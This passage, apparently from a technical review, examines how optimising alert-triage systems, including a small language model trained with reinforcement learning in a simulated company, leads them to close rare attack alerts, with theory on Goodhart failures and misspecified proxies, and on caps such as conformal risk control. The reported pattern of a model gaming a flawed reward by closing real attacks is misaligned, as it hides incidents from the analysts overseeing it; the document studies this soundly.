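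Insurers face the same difficulty with fraud. They typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and never look at those with the lowest. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) reports simulations in which a model that learned this way could fail to find the true pattern of fraud, however many claims the insurer investigated. Selecting claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted chance of fraud, appeared to solve the problem. The general conditions under which a selection method works are still a conjecture.

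Proportional selection would pick an alert rated at 1 in 10,000 a thousandth as often as one rated at 1 in 10, even if the threat behind the first would do a thousand times more harm, so the organisation should weight the draw by severity. A computer should make the draw. Revelas and colleagues show that a developer can update the model as if the claims had come from a purely random sample, but only if the selection depends on nothing beyond the recorded results. An analyst who opens a closed alert on a hunch may break this condition by using information that the model never sees.

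Missing labels also distort comparisons between systems. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge grants release. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar problem at a small-loans company. It was easy to test an AI system on loans it would have refused but human loan officers had approved, because those loans had repayment records, but there were no such records for applications the officers had refused and the AI would have approved.

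A buyer who tests a new triage system on old alerts has the same problem. Suppose the new system would have flagged for review 500 alerts that the old one closed. Anywhere from 0 to 500 of them could have been real. If the test data label every closed alert harmless, all 500 count as false alarms, even though flagging them may have been among the new system's best decisions. The buyer could get a fair estimate of how many were real by having analysts read a random 100, unless only one or two of the 500 were real.

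### Nine years of exclusions

One-sided feedback can cause trouble even without a learning system, as with the hand-written exclusions in the SigmaHQ rules. Excluding an activity is like permanently closing that type of alert, because nobody sees whether the activity is still harmless.

The count of 1,642 exclusions added against 304 withdrawn depends on how Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recognised an exclusion. Maintainers don't mark these edits, so the researchers had to infer them from the text of the rules. They reduced each version of a rule to a list of conditions and sorted these into conditions that select events and conditions that exclude them. An edit counted as a new exclusion if it met two tests:

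- The number of excluding conditions grew, or it stayed the same while the conditions listed more values, such as another program's name.
- The number of selecting conditions did not grow.

The second test leaves out edits that both extend a rule to new events and add an exclusion to limit the alerts from those events. Counting the listed values also matters, because 503 of the 1,642 exclusions (31%) only added values to an existing list.

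One of the researchers checked the method by hand on 120 edits, without seeing the maintainers' explanations. Of the 58 flagged edits that could be judged, 48 (83%) were exclusions, so the true total is probably closer to 1,360. Mistakes of this kind affect both counts, so the ratio between them is more reliable than either count. The pattern was also widespread. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up excluding more than at the start and 37 ended up excluding less.

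The rule histories came from *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026), which found that maintainers had revised the detection logic of about 56% of rules at least once. When maintainers reversed a revision, they typically did so within five days, but that figure covers only the reversed revisions, so it doesn't show that maintainers correct rules promptly in general. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran calculated their three-year figure of 86.7% by following each exclusion from the day a maintainer added it, including those still in force when the data ended in April 2026. About half of the removals came within six months and three-quarters within a year, and there were almost none after two years.

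Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only cover for an attack technique, 63 (89%) were still in force, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on the other rules. A difference this small could easily arise by chance. However, only eight exclusions in the smaller group had been removed, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

An old exclusion isn't necessarily wrong. Software that caused false alarms in 2022 may well still cause them, and Dhananjeyan and Kumaran couldn't tell which exclusions had become unsafe. SigmaHQ is a shared collection, so its history may differ from that of a single company's rules. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that maintainers usually reconsider a rule because it has fired, and an exclusion removes that prompt. They didn't test this explanation, though it fits the timing of the removals. In one rule they examined closely, 24 of 27 exclusions were still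 in force, and a maintainer had replaced the other three with slightly different versions.

An expiry date would prompt someone to review an exclusion, but the reviewer would still have no evidence of what the rule had been filtering out. To collect it, an organisation could keep the old version of the rule running in the background and send an analyst a random sample of the alerts that only the old version raises.

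## Testing what stronger optimisation does to rare alerts

A random sample of closures shows how a triage system performs with its current settings. If the developer trains the system harder on the same objective, its score will probably rise, but it may handle rare alerts worse. To test for this, the developer can keep some kinds of incident out of training and compare how many alerts from these held-out types the system closes before and after the extra training.

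Hardly any published studies test how stronger optimisation affects rare alerts in alert triage. Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) contains the most direct test.

### Language models in a simulated company

Canale built a simulated company based on what Google has published about its infrastructure. Its 200 employees and their 343 devices produce about 415,000 log events a day. The simulator plants attacks of 26 types among these events, along with harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage. Detectors pick out suspicious events, and a fusion stage combines the signals about each person, device or service into alerts. A language model reads each alert along with up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as whether the employee is on call. It labels the alert "malicious", "benign"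 or "needs review", and a reasonably confident "benign" closes it.

The simulator records every attack, so Canale could count misses exactly, which no working SOC can do. Because an attack often raises several alerts, Canale counted it as erased only when none of them was left.

The first test used two of Google's Gemini models without extra training. The fusion stage detected 39 of 73 attacks over a day and a half of simulated activity.

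| Triage by | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, and the share of remaining alerts that were real rose from 57% to 88%. A manager who looked only at workload and precision would have been pleased. When Canale repeated a run, each of the 169 alerts got the same verdict as before, including the mistaken ones, so asking the same model for a second opinion would not have caught the missed attacks.

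Removing the background information cut the share of all attacks that survived flash-lite's triage from 30% to 21%. The share rose to 47% when flash-lite could search the logs for itself, but false alarms went up to 18.7 a day. Canale also tried a fixed rule that let the model close an alert only if the model was at least 90% confident and the fusion stage had scored the alert's risk below 0.9. This recovered 6 of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had erased, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

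### Training a small model

Canale then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters that can run on a single graphics processor. It first had supervised training, in which it learned to reproduce the correct answers for past alerts. After that came reinforcement learning, in which the model gave eight answers to each alert, a program scored them, and training made the better answers more likely. These were the main rewards:

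| Model's verdict | If the alert is a false alarm | If the alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | +1 | −1 |
| Needs review | 0 | +0.5 |
| Malicious | −0.5 | +1 |

Smaller terms rewarded the model for citing the right events. The scheme looks sensible, since it pays for correct answers and penalises closing an attack. But in the notation of the break-even formula, a is 1, b is 0, c is 1 and d is 0.5, which gives

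1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4

Closing an alert therefore earns a higher expected reward than reviewing it whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. Above 50%, "malicious" scores highest, so "needs review" is the best answer only between 40% and 50%. For a severe problem in the example queue, the right threshold for review was 1 in 10,000, which is 4,000 times lower than 40%. To reach it with this scheme, Canale would have had to raise the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to about 9,998.

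For the main comparison, Canale left ten of the 26 attack types out of training. Four of those ten produced a total of 83 alerts that reached the model. Canale tested every version of the model on these 83 alerts, 170 alerts from familiar attack types and 159 false alarms.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Held-out attack alerts closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one round | 10.6% | 36.1% | 89.3% |
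| Supervised, two rounds | 2.4% | 13.3% | 88.7% |
| One round, then reinforcement learning (run 1) | 33.5% | 85.5% | 98.7% |
| The same, run 2 | 14.1% | 56.6% | 95.0% |
| The same, run 3 | 17.1% | 67.5% | 94.3% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 17.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| Run 2 with a five-fold penalty for closing an attack | 13.5% | 43.4% | 96.2% |
| Run 3 with a five-fold penalty for closing an attack | 17.6% | 69.9% | 96.2% |

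All six reinforcement-learning runs closed more alerts of every kind than the model they started from, and the increase was largest for held-out attacks. A second round of supervised training had the opposite effect and closed almost as many false alarms as the first, so more training is not dangerous in itself. Relying on a single run can also be misleading, because a developer who had done only run 2 would have put the damage at 57%, compared with 86% from run 1.

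In one experiment, however, reinforcement learning made the model close fewer attack alerts. When Canale included every attack type in training, the share closed fell from 26.9% of 186 attack alerts after supervised training to 15.6% after reinforcement learning, while the model still closed 97% of the false alarms. Canale ran this experiment only once. The starting model also closed a much larger share of attacks than the one in the main comparison (27% against 11% for familiar types), so reinforcement learning may simply pull a model towards the closure rate that its reward favours, whether it starts above or below that rate. Canale suggests this explanation but doesn't claim to have established it.

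### Why the larger penalty had mixed effects

A five-fold penalty lowers the break-even probability from 40% to about 15%, so the model should have closed fewer attacks. The closure rate for held-out attack types fell from 56.6% to 43.4% in one run but rose slightly, from 67.5% to 69.9%, in the other.

Part of the reason is the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each alert, it subtracts the average reward of the eight answers from each answer's reward, then divides by their standard deviation. If the alert is an attack, and seven answers say "needs review" and one says "benign", the original penalty gives rewards of 0.5 for each of the seven and −1 for the other. The adjusted score for "benign" is then −2.47. The five-fold penalty changes −1 to −5, but the reward's distance from the average and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, so the adjusted score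 is still −2.47. The size of the penalty matters only when the eight answers earn at least three different rewards.

Suppose the model can't tell certain alerts apart and always answers either "benign" or "needs review". After the adjustment, each attack pushes the model towards review just as hard as each false alarm pushes it towards closing. Training then favours closing whenever fewer than half of these alerts are real, regardless of the payoffs. A designer who sets the reward to break even at a 15% probability of attack may still get a threshold close to the 50% that plain accuracy would give.

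Only 18 to 39 of the 320 alerts in each run changed the model. When all eight answers to an alert earn the same reward, their adjusted scores are zero and the model learns nothing from that alert. The small number of alerts that changed the model may also explain why the runs differed so much.

### Fixed rules around the model

Canale's recommended system gives the model much less to decide. Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model handles only the rest, and it can close an alert only if its confidence is at least 90%. The fusion stage also passes risk between linked people, devices and services, so one attack tends to raise alerts in several places.

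This system detected 127 of 209 attacks across three simulated worlds of two days each. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, and the other 25 depended on it.

| Model at the end | False alarms a day | Attacks erased, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, one supervised round | 2.2 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B, one round and reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
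| Qwen3-4B, two supervised rounds | 10.2 | 0 |

Of the three small models, the one with the fewest false alarms erased most of the attacks it could have, so a buyer who compared them by false alarms would have picked it. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but every one of those attacks had another alert left. Without the rule on confidence and risk, it would have erased four attacks and spared analysts another 2.5 false alarms a day. The quality of the incoming alerts mattered more. In one world, Gemini 4 preserved 37% of all attacks when it triaged alerts from a simpler fusion stage and 67% when it triaged alerts from the recommended one, with 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases.

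Canale then generated three new worlds, in which Gemini 4 erased four attacks, two of them of held-out types. The rules limit the damage a model can do but don't eliminate it.

The system did badly on unfamiliar attacks for a different reason. It lost most of them before any model could close their alerts. It detected 113 of the 128 attacks of types for which Canale had tuned the detection rules (88%), but only 14 of the other 81 (17%), and Gemini 4 changed neither figure.

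### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulated company logs everything and knows which device belongs to whom, which few real companies do. When Canale ran the detection systems on a real log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the systems found the staged attack activity only once within 100 false alarms a day. The two-day worlds contain about 49 attacks a day against 200 people, and 57% of the alerts available for training came from attacks. In a real queue, far more alerts would fall below a 40% chance of being real, so the same reward would favour closing alerts more often.

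The figures for held-out types depend heavily on one type, misuse of emergency access, which accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts. The model closed 25 of those 56 after one supervised round and between 41 and 55 after reinforcement learning with the original penalty. These attacks were also new to the model but not rare in the test, so the experiment is better evidence about the first incident of a new kind than about a known kind that turns up once a year. The model is also small, and Canale trained and tested it on worlds from the same simulator.

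Canale's reward also differed from a workload target, because it used the true answer for every alert and took points away for each attack closed. That is a better reward than a real organisation could build from closure times, which makes the result more worrying. However, nobody has yet run the same experiment with a reward for closure speed or a quiet queue.

### Other tests from 2026

The other tests mostly measure models without further training. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 correctly classified 98% of a set of 100 alerts, half of which were real. It scored 97.1% on a second set of 35 alerts, but only five of those were real and it missed one. That single mistake gave a miss rate of 20%, though five alerts are far too few to estimate the true rate.

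Tsegai and colleagues found that searches returning nothing were a major reason their five standard designs missed so many attack alerts. One design, which searches the logs step by step, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty search may mean that nothing happened, or that the model looked in the wrong place. This matters for rare incidents, which may leave few traces. In a second scenario, their improved system missed one of 20 attack alerts after searching for a web address that appeared only once in the logs.

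More computation didn't help those standard designs. The simplest one, which makes a few searches and then decides, missed the fewest attack alerts. The one that used the most computation produced more than six times as much text per alert because it checked its own answers, and it missed 70.2% of attack alerts. Its self-checking corrected 25 wrong decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

Their improved system missed seven of 225 attack alerts in the main test. Four of those seven were among the five alerts from the two rarest stages of the attack, and the other three were among the remaining 220. Tsegai and colleagues reasonably consider five alerts too few to support a conclusion, but a buyer who saw only the average miss rate of 3.1% could easily overlook this pattern.

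Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, used reinforcement learning on alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company. They required that at most 10% of the alerts sent to analysts be false alarms, and the trained system sent none. But its scores over the whole queue ranked real alerts above false ones no better than chance. The selection without false alarms contained at most about 11,000 alerts, while analysts had labelled 37,205 as real, so the system left out at least 70% of the real alerts. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The limit applied only to false alarms, and a system can meet such a limit by sending analysts only the easy cases.

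### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical reason to expect this kind of trouble. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources mean they cannot all increase for ever. A machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value.

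The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the machine has finished optimising, but an attribute missing from the proxy is still above its minimum. The machine could reduce that attribute a little, use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so it had not finished optimising.

In a SOC, the shared resource is the analysts' attention. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week to divide between common and rare alerts. Work on each kind has diminishing returns, with a value of ten times the square root of the hours spent on it. The objective counts only the work on common alerts.

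| Hours on common alerts | Hours on rare alerts | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 45 | 134 |
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 141 |
| 80 | 20 | 89 | 134 |
| 95 | 5 | 97 | 120 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At first the score and the true value rise together, because the team was spending too long on rare alerts. After the halfway point the score keeps rising but the true value falls, most steeply at the end. Early success is therefore poor evidence that the objective is safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in an example about content recommendation, where the shared resource is the user's attention. In their example, the true value eventually falls whichever two of the four attributes the proxy includes.

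A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can exceed any given amount. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. Hours of attention can't fall below zero, so the loss in the table stops at 41 units. An unnoticed incident can cause a much larger loss, although that loss is also finite in any real company.

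The theorem assumes that the attributes compete for resources, which isn't always true in triage. Canale's second round of supervised training improved the handling of both familiar and held-out attacks, presumably because they share features. When an attack raises several alerts, closing one of them may also save time without hiding the attack. The theorem applies fully to a severe problem that raises a single unusual alert, because catching it requires spending time that the objective rewards saving.

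Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to make optimising an incomplete proxy helpful. One is to hold the missing attributes constant, which in a SOC could mean reserving a fixed number of hours for rare alerts. The other is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it counts whatever matters most at the time. This second method guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes no resources and changes things slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy.

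### Whether rare, huge errors are to blame

Another line of theory treats the proxy as the goal plus an error. A manager who tries thousands of triage settings and keeps the one with the best score may have found a good setting, or one whose score is inflated by a large error. Which is more likely depends on how often extreme errors occur.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work this out in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the true value and X is the error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with large losses in financial markets. Suppose X is heavy-tailed, V is much less so, and the two are independent. Then, as the manager demands ever higher scores, the average true value of the settings that qualify falls back to the average of all settings, because nearly every very high score comes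 from a very large error. If X has sufficiently light tails instead, and V has no upper limit, the average true value keeps rising with the score.

In one run, Canale tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A related result is that such a penalty can't guarantee a good outcome if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, because some other model can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

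These results don't carry over directly to a workload score. In the example queue, the score could be the number of alerts closed, with each closure saving one unit of review. The true value would then be the review saved minus the harm from misses.

| What the system closes | Score | Harm from misses | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 99,495 | 0 | 99,495 |
| False alarms and common real alerts | 99,995 | 5,000 | 94,995 |
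| Everything | 100,000 | 55,000 | 45,000 |

The score can't exceed 100,000, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. Canale's reward was bounded too, so heavy tails can't explain why the drift penalty failed to help. But optimising a bounded score can still do a lot of damage. In the table, the last five closures raise the score by 0.005% and destroy more than half of the true value.

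The independence assumption also fails, because the discrepancy here is the harm from misses, so for any given score, a larger discrepancy means a lower true value. The reassuring result about light tails depends on that assumption and doesn't apply here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but occur only when that value is middling. Selecting for very high scores then yields an average true value of zero instead of one that rises without limit. They also tested two reward models for chatbots and found their rewards consistent with light tails. Other researchers have seen such rewards go wrong under heavy optimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value in practice.

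Capping an objective is a poor way to make it safe. Kwa and colleagues warn that if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, a cap removes the incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. In triage, capping the penalty for a miss has the same effect as a flat penalty.

### Goodhart's law or ordinary error

Models often do badly on data unlike anything in their training, whatever their objective. Before blaming Goodhart's law for Canale's result, it helps to be clear about what the law would predict. Manheim and Garrabrant, in a classification from 2018 that is now standard, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail:

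- Regressional failure comes from noise. The best of 50 settings on a test set is partly lucky, and will do a little worse in use.
- Extremal failure happens when the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Closing the first 90,000 alerts in the example queue may be harmless, but closing the last five is not.
- Causal failure comes from changing a measure that was only a symptom. Better detectors produce fewer alerts, but closing alerts doesn't improve the detectors.
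- Adversarial failure needs someone with other aims who exploits the proxy, such as an attacker who learns which alerts the system closes.

A workload target is prone to causal failure from the start, and to extremal failure as the developer optimises for it harder. Canale's reward is harder to classify because it used true answers, but its penalty for closing a real alert was too small.

Before any reinforcement learning, the model closed 36% of held-out attack alerts but only 11% of familiar ones, so unfamiliarity caused errors by itself. Reinforcement learning then raised both figures on the same test alerts, so unfamiliarity can't explain all of the errors.

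Canale hypothesises that the model learned to close alerts it considered less than 40% likely to be attacks, and that held-out types got the lowest estimates. The counts for familiar types allow a rough check. In run 1, reinforcement learning led the model to close 39 more attack alerts and 15 more false alarms, so 72% of the extra closures were attacks. The share was 40% in run 2, 58% in run 3 and 55% with the drift penalty. A model with accurate estimates would have gained nothing by closing groups of alerts that were mostly real attacks. In run 1, the model's reward on these alerts probably fell, unless it also changed many verdicts on attacks from "needs review" to "malicious". Under Goodhart's law, we would expect the proxy to rise while the goal suffers. Here both seem to have got worse on fresh data, which fits poor estimates better, though a reward that penalised those mistakes only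 lightly may well have contributed.

Canale couldn't settle the question from the model's estimates, because the trained models had learned from their training examples to give a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. The five-fold penalty couldn't settle it either, since GRPO cancelled much of the change. Canale suggests changing which answer gets the higher reward, instead of the size of the penalty for a wrong one. For example, reviewing a false alarm could get the same reward as closing it. Closing an alert would then never get a higher reward than reviewing it, and GRPO couldn't undo that.

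A full experiment would combine this change with a second one, in which the developer adds labelled examples of the missing attack types without changing the reward.

| Change | If the reward causes the closures | If unfamiliarity causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Pay equally for reviewing and closing a false alarm | The model closes far fewer attacks of every type | It still closes many attacks of held-out types |
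| Add examples of the missing types | Reinforcement learning still raises closures | Closures of those types fall to the level of familiar ones |

Every version should start from the same supervised model, and each needs several runs because Canale's runs differed so much. The developer should calculate the model's estimates from the probability it assigns to each verdict, and track the reward on fresh alerts throughout training. Canale's single run with all attack types resembles the second change. Closures fell in that run, but it is a weak test because it started from a different model.

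A developer could use the answer to decide what to fix. If the reward is the cause, more examples won't help much until the reward changes. If unfamiliarity is the cause, a better reward won't be enough, because the system will still classify a new kind of attack as harmless with high confidence. For that case, Canale proposes a fixed rule that prevents the system from closing any alert whose signals never appeared in training, but has not tested it.

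## Choosing an objective that protects rare signals

An organisation can build concern for rare alerts into its objective in several ways. It can attach a cost to each miss, cap the share of real alerts that the system may close, rank alerts to fit the hours its staff have, favour unfamiliar alerts, or send doubtful ones to a person. These methods can disagree sharply about which system is better. In the example queue, a review costs one unit, a missed common problem 10 and a missed severe problem 10,000. Suppose a vendor offers two systems for it:

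| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms closed | 90% | 70% |
| Common problems missed | 10 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Severe problems missed | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Alerts reviewed | about 10,440 | about 30,330 |
| Overall miss rate | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Total cost | about 60,500 | about 40,600 |

System A needs a third as many reviews as System B and misses a smaller share of the real alerts, yet its total loss is about 50% higher. That loss even exceeds the 55,000 units that would be lost by closing all 100,000 alerts unread, because A's reviews add 10,440 units and prevent only 4,900 units of harm.

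### Costs weighted by severity

The most direct objective is the total cost itself. If C_k is the cost of missing a problem of kind k, the system should minimise

number of reviews + sum over all kinds of (C_k × misses of kind k)

For a single alert, this means reviewing it when

p₁ × C₁ + p₂ × C₂ + … > 1

where p_k is the chance that the alert is a real problem of kind k. The left-hand side is the harm that the organisation can expect if it closes the alert. For an alert that could only be one kind of problem, the break-even probability is still 10% if the problem is common and 0.01% if it is severe.

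If the system can't tell how serious a problem would be, it has to use the average harm. The 505 real alerts would cause 55,000 units of harm if missed, or about 109 each, so the break-even probability for a review is about 0.9%. That threshold is about 11 times too low for common problems and about 92 times too high for severe ones. The system therefore has to estimate what kind of problem an alert might indicate as well as whether it is real. An alert with a 5% chance of being a common problem and a 0.02% chance of being a severe one has an expected harm of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 units, which justifies a review mostly because of the small chance of a severe problem.

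In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) apply a simpler version to security alerts. They first correct the detector's probabilities against known outcomes. Their penalty for a miss is ten times that for a false alarm, which gives a break-even probability of 9.1%. (The example queue gives 10% because it also counts one unit for reviewing a real alert.) In their simulations, the method reduced the total penalty for errors by orders of magnitude compared with escalating only alerts that an uncorrected detector rated at 70% or more. Some of that reduction was guaranteed, because they scored both methods with the penalties they had used to set the threshold. They also assign the same penalty to every missed attack, so their threshold would close most of the severe alerts that the example queue needs to review.

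Building severity weights into training can cause problems. In the example queue, five alerts would carry 50,000 of the 55,000 units of possible penalty, so one wrong label among them could change the model more than hundreds of ordinary alerts would. Canale's larger penalty also had mixed effects, partly because the training method cancelled much of it. It is usually safer to train the model to estimate probabilities and apply the severity weights afterwards, when the system decides which alerts to close. The organisation can then change a severity weight without retraining the model.

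### A five-fold penalty for heart alarms

A well-known contest shows what happens when the penalty for a miss is higher than usual but still flat. PhysioNet, an online archive of medical recordings, runs a yearly competition, and in 2015 it asked for software to silence false heart alarms in intensive care. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, describe the data: 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening heart rhythms, each of which at least two experts had judged true or false. The organisers kept 500 of them hidden as a test, 157 of which were true. The score was

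100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

Here TP and TN are the numbers of true and false alarms that the software classified correctly, FP is the number of false alarms it let through, and FN is the number of true alarms it silenced. The organisers wanted to treat silenced true alarms "especially harshly", but they did not derive the factor of five from any estimate of harm.

If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, silencing an alarm lowers the expected penalty whenever its chance of being true is below 1 in 6. The contest's exact threshold depended on the entry's score, because a miss changed both the numerator and the denominator of the scoring formula. At the winning score, the threshold was about 19%, so the contest rewarded software for silencing an alarm that had a 15% chance of signaling a life-threatening event.

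The winning real-time entry, by Plešinger and colleagues, silenced 88% of the false alarms and 8% of the true ones, or roughly 13 of the 157. In a second event, entrants could use another 30 seconds of data recorded after the alarm. One entry then silenced 80% of the false alarms and 1% of the true ones, and scored 85.04. Another silenced 88% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones, and scored 84.96. Many hospitals would care a great deal about the difference between losing 1% and 5% of true alarms, but the two scores differed by only 0.08 points.

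The formula also treated all five rhythms alike. Only six of the true test alarms were for ventricular fibrillation or flutter, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Software that silenced all six and classified everything else correctly would still have scored 94. Clifford's *False alarm reduction in critical care* reports that contestants' best score was 100 for extreme tachycardia (a very fast heartbeat) but 76.7 for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the lower chambers. A different entrant scored highest on each rhythm. The editorial calls it "debatable" whether silencing 1% of true alarms is acceptable in a clinic, and suggests reconsidering how long a monitor may wait before it sounds.

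Researchers still use the 2015 formula to compare software for ventricular tachycardia alarms. For its 2025 contest, PhysioNet scored entrants by how many real cases they found within a fixed number of tests. Other researchers have put a statistical limit on how many true alarms the software may silence.

### A cap on the overall miss rate

A cap avoids the need to price a miss. The organisation chooses the largest share of real alerts it will tolerate losing, α, and the system minimises

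number of reviews, subject to misses / real alerts ≤ α

Ndichu and colleagues similarly recommend comparing alert filters by how much each one shortens the queue at the same miss rate, and testing them on alerts that arrived later than the training data. Comparing filters at the same miss rate is clearly better than counting closures, because a system can no longer score well by closing everything.

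But a cap of 3% on the example queue allows 15 misses, so System A meets it despite closing all five severe alerts and ten common ones, while B, at 5.1%, fails. Stronger optimisation would tend to produce the same result. Suppose the five severe alerts belong to a type with 10,000 alerts a year, and the 500 common ones are spread over the other 90,000. Closing the whole severe type avoids 2,000 reviews per miss, compared with 180 for the rest of the queue, so a system with a limited number of misses will close the severe type first. The cap would have to be below 1% to rule out missing all five severe alerts, and below 0.2% to rule out missing even one.

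### How conformal risk control enforces a cap

A system that missed 3% of real alerts in last year's data may miss more next year. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces a way to choose a threshold that keeps the average miss rate under the cap. The method works with any model that gives each alert a score, but a poor model will have to send many more alerts for review.

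For triage, the steps are:

1. Collect n past alerts that were real and that the developer did not use in training.
2. Have the model score each one.
3. For each possible threshold, count k, the number of these real alerts that the system would have closed.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 500 real alerts and a cap of 3%, k can be at most 14, even though 15 misses would be exactly 3%. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next real alert, whose score nobody knows yet, so the method counts it as a miss to be safe.

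The guarantee follows from where the next real alert would rank by score among the 500 old ones. If the new alert is no different from the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 501 places. The system closes it only if it falls in one of the lowest 15, which has a chance of 15/501, or just under 3%.

This is an average over many possible sets of past alerts, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses more. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines growths in medical images, with a cap of 10% on the share of each growth that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the results must have been above 10%. An organisation that wants more certainty can use a stricter method. According to *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke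 Detectors* (2026), this method keeps the error below the chosen level with high probability.

A developer can also account for the cap during training, instead of adding the threshold at the end. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reports that this reduced the false positive rate on tumour images by 23% to 42% on average, with the same guarantee. In triage, that would mean fewer unnecessary reviews for the same miss rate on familiar incidents.

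### Why the guarantee lapses for new kinds of incident

The argument about ranks depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old alerts and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new kind of incident breaks this assumption. The model has learned nothing about it and may score it far lower than past incidents, so the chance that the system closes it could be anything up to 100%.

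Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured how badly the guarantee can fail, using a conformal rule meant to close at most 5% of attacks. They inserted attacks from seven families into real web traffic and held out one family at a time, using it neither to train the model nor to set any threshold. With ModernBERT, a small language model they trained on the other six families, the rule closed 1.2% of the familiar attacks. It closed 5% or less of the attacks in four of the held-out families, but 11%, 43% and 65% in the other three.

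The model could detect even the worst of those families after training on it. In a related test where the model could send 5% of harmless traffic for closer inspection, it sent 99.8% of that family's attacks when it had trained on the family and 55% when it hadn't. Without that training, the share also varied from 50% to 81% over ten training runs, although every run handled familiar attacks well. Good results on known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle new ones.

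Jev, a commercial model used without further training, did far better under the same conformal rule and lost at most 2.5% of any family. But its developer hasn't disclosed its training data, and all seven families are public, so Jev may have been trained on them. A broadly trained model is still a reasonable choice for a queue where new incidents are likely, as long as the buyer doesn't treat this result as a guarantee.

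The assumption can fail in less obvious ways too. Attackers and products change, so last year's incidents may not resemble next year's. Past alerts also count as real only if somebody recognised them, so the calculated miss rate leaves out any kind of real alert that analysts have always closed.

### Caps on two different rates

A vendor who promises an error rate below 5% may mean the share of real alerts that the system closes, or the share of closed alerts that are real. In the example queue, a system that closed everything would miss every real alert, but it would still meet the promise under the second definition because only 0.5% of its closed alerts would be real.

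*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) caps this second rate for ventricular tachycardia alarms. The rate is more useful there because 29% of the alarms in the data were true. With a 5% cap, the paper's simpler system silenced 74.8% of the false alarms in the official test and 1.5% of the true ones (between one and three of 137 in each of three training runs). In a larger set of tests with a more complex version, raising the cap from 5% to 10% increased the number of silenced true alarms more than sixfold, from 105 to 690 out of 4,323. An organisation should therefore look at both rates before it relaxes either one.

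Other guarantees use a different denominator. In *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), software labels attack alerts with the technique behind them and may decline to label some. The guarantee limits wrong labels as a share of all attack alerts, including those the software declined to label. If the software labelled only 10% of the alerts and got half of those wrong, its error rate by this measure would be 5%.

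### Separate caps for each kind of alert

If an overall cap lets the system sacrifice severe alerts, the obvious repair is to give each kind its own cap:

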